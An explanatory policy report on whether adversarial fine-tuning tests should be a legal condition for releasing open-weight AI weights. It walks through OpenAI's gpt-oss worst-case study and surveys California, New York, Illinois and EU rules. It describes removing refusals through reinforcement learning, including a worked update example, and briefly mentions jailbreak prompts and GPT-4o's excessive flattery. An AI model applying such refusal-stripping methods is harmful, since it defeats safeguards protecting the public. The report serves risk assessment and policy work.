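# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a legal condition for releasing open-weight AI models

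## Why a model's own refusals say little once its weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and some publish how often the model refuses. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, which can remove the refusals or make the model better at the dangerous task itself. Before releasing the weights, a developer can run an adversarial fine-tuning test, in which it trains a copy of the model as a hostile user might and measures what the copy can do. OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. One proposed rule would legally require developers to run this kind of test, publish the results, and release the weights only if the results were acceptable.

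### Weights, fine-tuning and the missing undo

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic on them. Each weight sets roughly how strongly one node in the model's network influences another, and together the weights determine what text the model produces from a given input. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and it fits on a single high-end graphics chip. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years of work for one chip, and anyone who downloads the file gets the result. The model refuses requests because training pushed the weights to values that produce refusals, and the file contains no separate rule such as "refuse questions about nerve agents".

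Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. In the simplest version, someone collects prompts and writes the answer they want for each. The training program computes how probable the model currently makes the wanted answer, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that answer more probable. Let θ stand for the weights and L(θ) for a "loss" that is high when the wanted answer is improbable. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the step size. Reinforcement learning, the other common version, does not require example answers. The model makes several attempts, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

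Developers teach refusals with these same methods, so a user who wants to remove the refusals can run the developer's procedure with the opposite examples. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted in 2024 that altering released weights is much easier than training a new model, and takes fewer resources and less technical knowledge. The very largest models are a partial exception because fine-tuning them still takes a lot of computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced this guidance jointly.

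A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that users were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

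A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this deters many casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it, run it and share it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody switch to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists access control, misuse detection and safeguard updates among the options a developer permanently loses once the weights are public. Any check that might lead a developer to withhold the weights therefore has to happen before publication.

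### Refusal removal and capability training

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. Refusal removal makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, while capability training makes it better at a dangerous kind of task.

Suppose a company trains a cooking model to refuse every question about alcohol, then publishes it. The model's original training text contained plenty of mojito recipes. Someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred questions about drinks, each with an ordinary helpful answer, and afterwards it gives a mojito recipe when asked. This kind of fine-tuning, called refusal removal, stops the model from refusing but teaches it almost nothing about mojitos.

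The same model will talk about bread, but it is poor at working out why a loaf failed. Given a description of a flat, gummy sourdough, it returns a generic list of possible causes. A baker then collects a thousand descriptions of failed loaves, writes the correct diagnosis for each, trains the model on them, and lets it look things up in baking manuals during training. This is capability training because it makes the model good at diagnosis, a task it never refused.

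An attacker needs little subject knowledge to remove a model's refusals, and can easily see whether it worked because the model either answers or doesn't. Refusal removal has also become far more accessible in recent months, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Capability training requires data from the domain and someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their own biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also note that a model can gain dangerous abilities as a by-product when someone fine-tunes it for general science or defensive security work.

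Refusals can weaken by accident too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, warns that well-meaning users may damage a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. Casper and colleagues list other ways to modify a model besides fine-tuning, including merging two models, deleting selected weights, and steering the model's internal signals while it runs.

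### What a refusal rate measures

To measure a refusal rate, the developer sends the model a set of unsafe prompts and reports the share that it declines. Wallace and colleagues grant that these rates are useful but identify "one key flaw", which is that they describe the version of the model that the developer released, while a determined attacker will run a different version.

The objection is much weaker for a closed model. Users reach the model through the company's servers, so a hostile user faces the company's own weights and the filters around them. The refusal rate is still an incomplete measure, because people get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But the company can watch for abuse, patch the model and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the outside filters no longer offer protection either.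 Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, and a user who runs the model at home can just leave them out.

Refusal rates also measure only a model's willingness to answer, not its ability, and this would matter even if refusals were fairly hard to remove. For example, two cooking models might each decline 99 out of 100 questions about alcohol, though one was trained on text that never mentions drink and the other on every bartending manual in print. Their published refusal rates would be identical, but after refusal removal the first would produce nonsense and the second would answer competently. A third model that also learned nothing about drinks but declined only 40 of the 100 questions would have the worst refusal rate of the three, even though it couldn't help anyone make a cocktail.

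Giving the released model an exam doesn't solve this. If the bartending model declines every question on a cocktail test, it scores zero, and a reader could easily mistake the zero for ignorance. To find out what the weights contain, the tester first has to stop the model from refusing. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts.

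Refusals still offer some protection against people who never modify a model. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to the developer's own. But a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and post the result, which an ordinary user can then download with no special skill. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment of such a model requires an analysis of the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines likewise gives up on refusals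 as a durable safeguard for its own open-weight Inkling models, because anyone can train the refusals away.

### Which attacker, and how much risk

A worst-case test depends on its threat model, which is a stated assumption about who the attacker is and what skill, money, data and time they have. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang argues that developers often leave these assumptions implicit and should set them before the evaluation starts, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan in advance. The assumptions can determine the result, since a model might stay harmless in the hands of a hobbyist with 500 dollars and a free weekend but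 not in those of a funded team with six months. A developer therefore tells the public little if it reports only that it attacked its model and found nothing alarming.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra measures. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift towards creating known biological threats. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

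A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, regardless of what else is available. Its marginal risk is the risk that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a new model's marginal risk is near zero, even if its absolute risk is high.

The two measures can lead to opposite release decisions, and marginal risk has a known weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. Suppose a rule let every new release score up to 5 per cent higher on some test of dangerous ability than the best model already out. Fifteen successive releases could each pass and together roughly double the best available score. Zhang observes that agreed baselines are also hard to establish. A closed model is a different kind of baseline from an open one, because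 only the closed model can be withdrawn. Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk when it released Inkling, but it calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether the model might make existing harmful capability easier to use.

### To test, to publish, to withhold

The proposed rule sounds like a single requirement, but it contains three duties, and a legislature could adopt any of them without the others.

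A duty to test would require the developer to build a dangerous version of its own model. It would need staff who can run the training, data from the dangerous domain, computing time, and time between finishing the model and publishing it. It would then have to guard or delete the resulting weights. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. If it tested the model, found something alarming and published the weights anyway, it would have complied with the law, although it could hardly claim afterwards that it hadn't known of the danger.

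A duty to publish would make the results available to people who have no stake in the release. They could ask whether the assumed attacker was realistic, compare results across developers, and later check the prediction against what users did with the weights. The developer would have to decide how much of the method to disclose, since full details would help attackers. (Wallace and colleagues gave only high-level details and kept their modified weights private.) If publication were the only requirement, a company could skip the test and have nothing to publish, except perhaps an admission that it ran none.

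Only a duty to withhold the weights after bad test results would take the release decision away from the developer. Somebody would have to define bad results beforehand by choosing a capability threshold and deciding whether to measure absolute or marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend a voluntary version in which the developer fully releases a model in the green zone, stages or restricts the release of one in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of one in the red zone until it has re-evaluated the model. A developer that withholds weights may still be able to offer access through its own servers or admit vetted researchers, though that could be a poor substitute for a firm whose business rests on open releases. The duty would also change what the firm wants from the test, because a thorough attack might then block the release as well as take time and money.

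Lawyers would call a testing requirement a release precondition if the developer had to meet it before it could lawfully publish a model's weights. The term covers both a rule that the developer must run the test and a rule that it must pass. Governments have so far mostly demanded transparency and left the technical methods to companies, as Zhang wrote in June 2026.

Some people would make adversarial fine-tuning tests a condition of release, so that no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a powerful model without one. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" for open-weight release, but developers are free to ignore their guidance. Others would keep the test voluntary, as it was when OpenAI and Thinking Machines each ran one, published the results and made their own decision. A third position is based on the limits of testing.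 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that Zhang quotes, that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. On that view, a developer should not release a model that fails the test, but a pass is not enough to justify release. Someone who holds this view might still want the test to be compulsory, or might worry that a compulsory test would give false assurance.

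## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. In July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more safety tests were needed, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

The gpt-oss model card describes two questions that OpenAI investigated in addition to its usual checks. The first was whether a hostile user could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI had already found that the unmodified model stayed below its thresholds for High.

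Wallace and colleagues made three modified versions of gpt-oss-120b from a near-final copy whose abilities were similar to the released model's. In one version they only removed the refusals. They trained another for biology and the third for cybersecurity. They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology they also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

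OpenAI also tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did no fine-tuning to increase it. They thought gpt-oss was not close to the High level and that a little more fine-tuning would hardly change that, since its main training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI ran only its standard tests, on the released model and on the version without refusals.

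### The assumed attacker

The threat model describes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data from the dangerous domain, and a large computing budget (Wallace and colleagues give the example of a seven-figure sum in dollars). This attacker can do a lot of extra training on a finished model but lacks the expertise and computing power to build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

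Cost alone doesn't make that distinction very sharp. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. But a new model costs more than its final training run, and a lack of expertise probably does more than a lack of money to keep such an attacker dependent on someone else's weights.

Wallace and colleagues then gave their hypothetical attacker the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few real attackers have. In the four-tier scheme of Tse and colleagues, this attacker is at least a professional team, and its tools resemble those of the well-resourced actors in the top tier. They gave the attacker this advantage deliberately. Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, said in a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that the goal was a rough "upper bound" on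 the harm adversaries could do.

### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, so they needed a grader but no example answers. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(y) be the grader's score for that answer. Training tries to raise the average score, which is the sum of π(y|x)·r(y) over all possible answers. Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program samples a few. In the simplest textbook version, it then changes the weights θ after each sampled answer by

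θ ← θ + η · (r(y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where r̄ is the average score of the sampled answers and η again sets the step size. An answer that scores above the average becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less probable.

Suppose a model answers an unsafe prompt eight times, refusing six times and complying twice. The grader scores compliance as 1 and refusal as 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the model toward each compliant answer with a weight of 0.75 and away from each refusal with a weight of 0.25. After many such rounds the model rarely refuses, and the grader only has to detect refusals. The method works only if the model sometimes complies at the start, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

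Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0 per cent. With mild adjustments to the training settings, the model also kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They needed to check this because a model that had lost ability would have scored badly on every later test, and the testers could have mistaken those low scores for safety.

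### Training and testing for biology

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser, so the model could alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. They focused on browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that it substantially raises scores on biology tests.

The training data combined public biology question sets, OpenAI's internal ones, browsing tasks from its Deep Research product and the prompts used to remove refusals. Early experiments had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The team therefore made one new dataset by having o3 insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

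OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own and recruited scientists with doctorates to provide expert baselines. The figures below come from Wallace and colleagues and from the model card.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
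| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers that are obscure to anyone outside the field | 80% for the experts' most common answer; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | A fix for an error in a commonly published protocol | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | A fix for an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below |

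The released gpt-oss scores roughly zero on the long-form questions because it refuses to answer them, while the fine-tuned version outscores the human experts. The questions on the other three tests are mostly harmless in themselves, so the released model seldom refuses them, and removing its refusals could do little to raise its scores.

The model's clearest weakness was finding errors in protocols. Each ProtocolQA question gives a protocol with a serious mistake and a description of the resulting failed experiment, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. Every model OpenAI tested scored below the median expert, even gpt-oss after training on this skill. This matters for whether the model reaches High in biology, because a novice whose experiment fails needs help finding the mistake. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed the method, thought ProtocolQA especially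 important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

ProtocolQA's protocols are public, so a model may have seen them in training. After comments from outside reviewers, OpenAI added a second test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes. Twelve other experts took the test to set a baseline. All the models, including o3, scored below this baseline.

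Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every one of the four tests except tacit knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead. (In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on that test too. A single point is well within the noise.) Against the open-weight models, the picture was less even:

- On tacit knowledge, it was comparable to Kimi K2.
- On ProtocolQA, it was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528.
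- On the long-form questions, the differences from all three rivals were within the noise.
- On TroubleshootingBench, it was better than all three by a statistically significant margin, and so was gpt-oss before the biology training.

Wallace and colleagues also tried spending more computing power on each answer. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently and took the most common choice, but scores did not improve. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it can't make up for missing knowledge, because it helps only when the right answer is already the most common one.

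#### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four tests. They cover work with certain pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a small number of experts have. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, it took a text-only part of the virology test, with 101 questions. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

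This result supports OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 less strongly than the four in-house tests do. But besides running question sets, SecureBio also gave the model design tasks and probed it by hand, and across all this work it found fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep. Still, METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's threshold for High, so a model that equals o3 on some tests is not far below that threshold.

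#### Whether filtering the training data helped

OpenAI had already tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of the original training text and cutting the text from several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. If it had, o4-mini should have done better in biology, but the two models scored about the same.

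Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that the reduction gave no easy gain in safety, and that an attacker might likewise get no quick gain by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is weaker because the comparison concerned datasets that OpenAI had halved, and an attacker could add back documents that it had removed altogether. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try this and that it might raise the scores.

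### Training and testing for cybersecurity

Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, website or encrypted file. A player who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof. The exercises suit reinforcement learning because the grader only has to check whether the submitted text matches the flag.

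Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 of these challenges, most of them at high-school or college level. The model worked in an isolated Linux environment with standard security tools and could browse the web. Because many solutions are online, the team blocked the websites that carried them, as well as any page that contained a flag or (with a few exceptions) a challenge's name. They saw no cheating with the browser. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges out of training for use in the final test.

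The scoring was generous, as it should be in a worst-case test. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge only once in 16 runs still gets more than half the credit.

Even so, the training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3's.

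The model did even worse on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker has to plan an operation and chain several weaknesses together. In one range, the model must move between several machines to break into an online shop. OpenAI rated four of its five ranges easy, but without hints every model scored 0 per cent on all five. The two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that scores were zero unless the models received hints, whereas OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints.

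Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for these tests, but they expect a security professional could solve every range and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They take a poor result as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. That seems reasonable, but when every model scores zero on a test, the result can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss closer to success.

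#### Other methods, and simply trying again

The team then looked for gains from methods other than reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3. They also changed the scaffold, the software that runs the model, so that the model proposed several actions at each step and picked the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

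An attacker can also just let the model retry until it succeeds. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional scores, in which the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts is

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would equal 1 and the formula would give the probability of at least one success in k tries. But a model that misreads a challenge once will often misread it again, so each retry helps less than the last, and an α below 1 accounts for this. If p were 10 per cent, for example, the chance of at least one success would pass 75 per cent after 14 independent tries, but with α at 0.5 it would take about 173.

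From the actual scores, OpenAI estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. OpenAI calls the estimate naive because it extends a fitted curve well past the data, and notes that its meaning depends on the attacker's situation. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private machine can fail 366 times unnoticed, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably can't.

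### Why biology improved more

Fine-tuning raised several biology scores substantially but barely changed the cybersecurity scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, neither of which helped much with cybersecurity.

The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model could browse but rarely did, even after training with browsing. It did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing found something helpful in only 4 per cent. This makes some sense, because a capture-the-flag player mostly has to work out what is wrong with a particular program, whereas many biology questions ask for facts that are already written down.

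The model's failures in cybersecurity also came mostly from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks on a computer. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks before release, so its researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

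This explanation matters for a legal rule because it suggests that most of the biology gain came from the cheap parts of the attack, removing refusals and attaching a browser. If so, an attacker with well below the seven-figure budget could have obtained much of that gain, and a smaller developer could have found much of it with a simpler test. But this holds for one model that its developer had already trained heavily. If a developer did less training before release, an attacker could add more.

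### From the scores to the decision to release

OpenAI assessed absolute risk by comparing fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was below High as well. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model with jailbreaks. The cybersecurity comparison used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

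The argument depends on the judgment about o3, which outsiders cannot easily check because OpenAI has not published its thresholds for High, as METR noted. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, arguing that other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little about an open-weight model after publishing it. They conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was freely available, without significantly advancing the frontier. Critics dispute whether marginal risk is the right thing to measure.

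The assessment of gpt-oss's marginal risk changed during testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's work. OpenAI added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison after other developers released them. According to the model card, these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the frontier. With the same scores, gpt-oss might therefore have looked like a larger step forward a few weeks earlier.

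#### An uneven comparison

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. They got around refusals by using jailbreak prompts (which OpenAI mentions in a later web edition of the model card) and by sampling repeated answers. In most of the tests, the rivals also had no browser. To partly make up for this, the team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web access. But they acknowledge underestimating what the rivals could do in the worst case.

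For OpenAI's decision, this error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than an equal comparison would have. If an unmodified rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, a fine-tuned rival would presumably match or beat it. Where gpt-oss came out ahead, as on TroubleshootingBench, the results don't show whether it would still have led if its rivals had been fine-tuned too. But the error also means that the study gives only a low estimate of how dangerous the open-weight models already in circulation were.

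#### What the test was said to decide

OpenAI presented the scores as one factor in its release decision rather than an automatic pass. Wallace and colleagues write that their paper does not make the final determination of risk, which also depends on threat models, available safeguards and other factors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), states that the findings "informed our decision to release" the models. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues no longer mention the decision and instead write that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

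None of these statements includes a score that would have stopped the release. A legal duty to withhold a model would require such a score. After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety issues in it.

OpenAI later relied on the same result when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of fine-tuned gpt-oss models that classify content according to a written policy. Their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data, so OpenAI decided that the earlier worst-case estimate applied to them too.

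### Limits that the authors admit

Wallace described the goal as an upper bound, but OpenAI warns in the model card that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds" on what the model can do. The assumed attacker was stronger than most real ones, which pushes the estimate up, but tried only some of the possible methods for a limited time, so someone else might find a better method.

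Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker could do more than they did. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real-world examples of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved results by having one agent track the work and assign parts of it to others. They did not give the model specialised security software beyond the usual packages, or combine it with other language models. They added knowledge mainly through reinforcement learning and browsing, but many harmful abilities may depend on knowledge that further training on raw text could supply.

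The measurements have weaknesses. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as proxies for dangerous work, and the models rank differently from test to test. Some margins of error are several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so a small lead may be due to chance. The scores also don't measure practical differences that might matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it makes things up.

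OpenAI's researchers consider the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss small, but they advise other developers to look at absolute risk too because, like Bengio and colleagues, they worry that small increases in risk add up. They also expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach the High capability level. Developers would then need new protections, such as ways to make models hard to fine-tune for particular tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

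Newer models have overtaken o3 and the three open-weight rivals that OpenAI used for comparison. SecureBio has since run the same four biology tests on a pre-release version of a much newer model, which set a new record on the virology test. A developer that repeated OpenAI's procedure today would need new reference models, and could release a more capable model than in August 2025 while still finding it "no worse than what is already available."

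## What current laws and codes require before weights are released

No law now in force explicitly requires developers to fine-tune their own models as an attacker would before publishing the weights. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test for the risks of later modification and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it. The closest commitment in effect today is a voluntary European code, whose signatories promise to test a model with the methods that relevant attackers could use and to release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The American state laws passed since the veto require developers to publish assessments but let them choose the tests.

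| Text | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Testing after fine-tuning | Publication | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Yes, by a method the developer chose | Safety protocol and audit report, but not full test results | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | In force | As the developer's own framework provides | Not mentioned | Summaries of results | No |
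| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | Not mentioned | As in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | As in California | Not mentioned | As in California, plus an audit report | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not specified | Documentation for regulators, not test results for the public | The Commission can restrict a model |
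| EU Code of Practice | In effect, voluntary | Yes | Yes, where relevant attackers could do it | Summaries where necessary | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other comparably grave harm. The final text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

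Before training began, the developer also had to write a safety protocol describing in detail "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The bill defined these modifications to include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", so the definition covered refusal removal, capability training and the web browser that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. A test like OpenAI's would have been an obvious way to comply. But the bill did not prescribe a method, and a developer might have tried to comply with only a written argument about what fine-tuning could achieve.

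The bill would have prohibited a developer from making a model available for public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It did not define "unreasonable" with a score or a capability threshold, so the developer would have first judged the risk based on the assessment, and the state's attorney general could have challenged that judgment.

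Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, but they only had to publish redacted versions of the protocol and of an annual audit report. They had to report the outcome of the risk assessment to the attorney general.

#### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

The bill made the original developer partly responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and that person became its developer. If the fine-tuning used less computing than that, the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent the copy from enabling a critical harm.

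The bill described a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning stayed under the computing limit but cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose refusals someone had removed for a few hundred dollars was not a derivative. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this, and the separate duty to test for post-training modifications had no minimum cost.

An earlier draft was stricter in one respect. According to a summary on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex, a developer would have had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. The developer would have had to predict this, because there would not yet be a model to fine-tune and test. The draft also contained a "limited duty exemption". An Assembly committee proposed removing it, according to the California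 State Assembly's analysis. The final version required the developer to plan the testing before training and do the assessment before release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). In his veto statement, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

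### State laws based on disclosure

Exactly a year later, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. It still uses 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model", but it dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

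SB 53 covers open-weight releases because its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model.

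The law therefore imposes a duty to publish, but it requires testing only indirectly, through a framework that the developer writes. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", but the law never requires the developer to withhold the weights, even after an alarming result.

SB 53 doesn't mention testing after fine-tuning. It arguably implies a duty to test, because it defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment, and deployment includes giving people a model to modify. A developer that publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. But the law doesn't say how to measure that risk.

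Two of the law's provisions could still matter for adversarial fine-tuning. First, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable when the developer includes it there. If OpenAI's framework said it would adversarially fine-tune every open-weight frontier model before release, OpenAI would break the law by skipping the test. It could amend the framework, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Second, the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might breach this rule if it cited a high refusal rate as evidence that an open-weight model was safe while knowing that users could easily remove the refusals, though no court has decided such a case.

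#### What counts as already available

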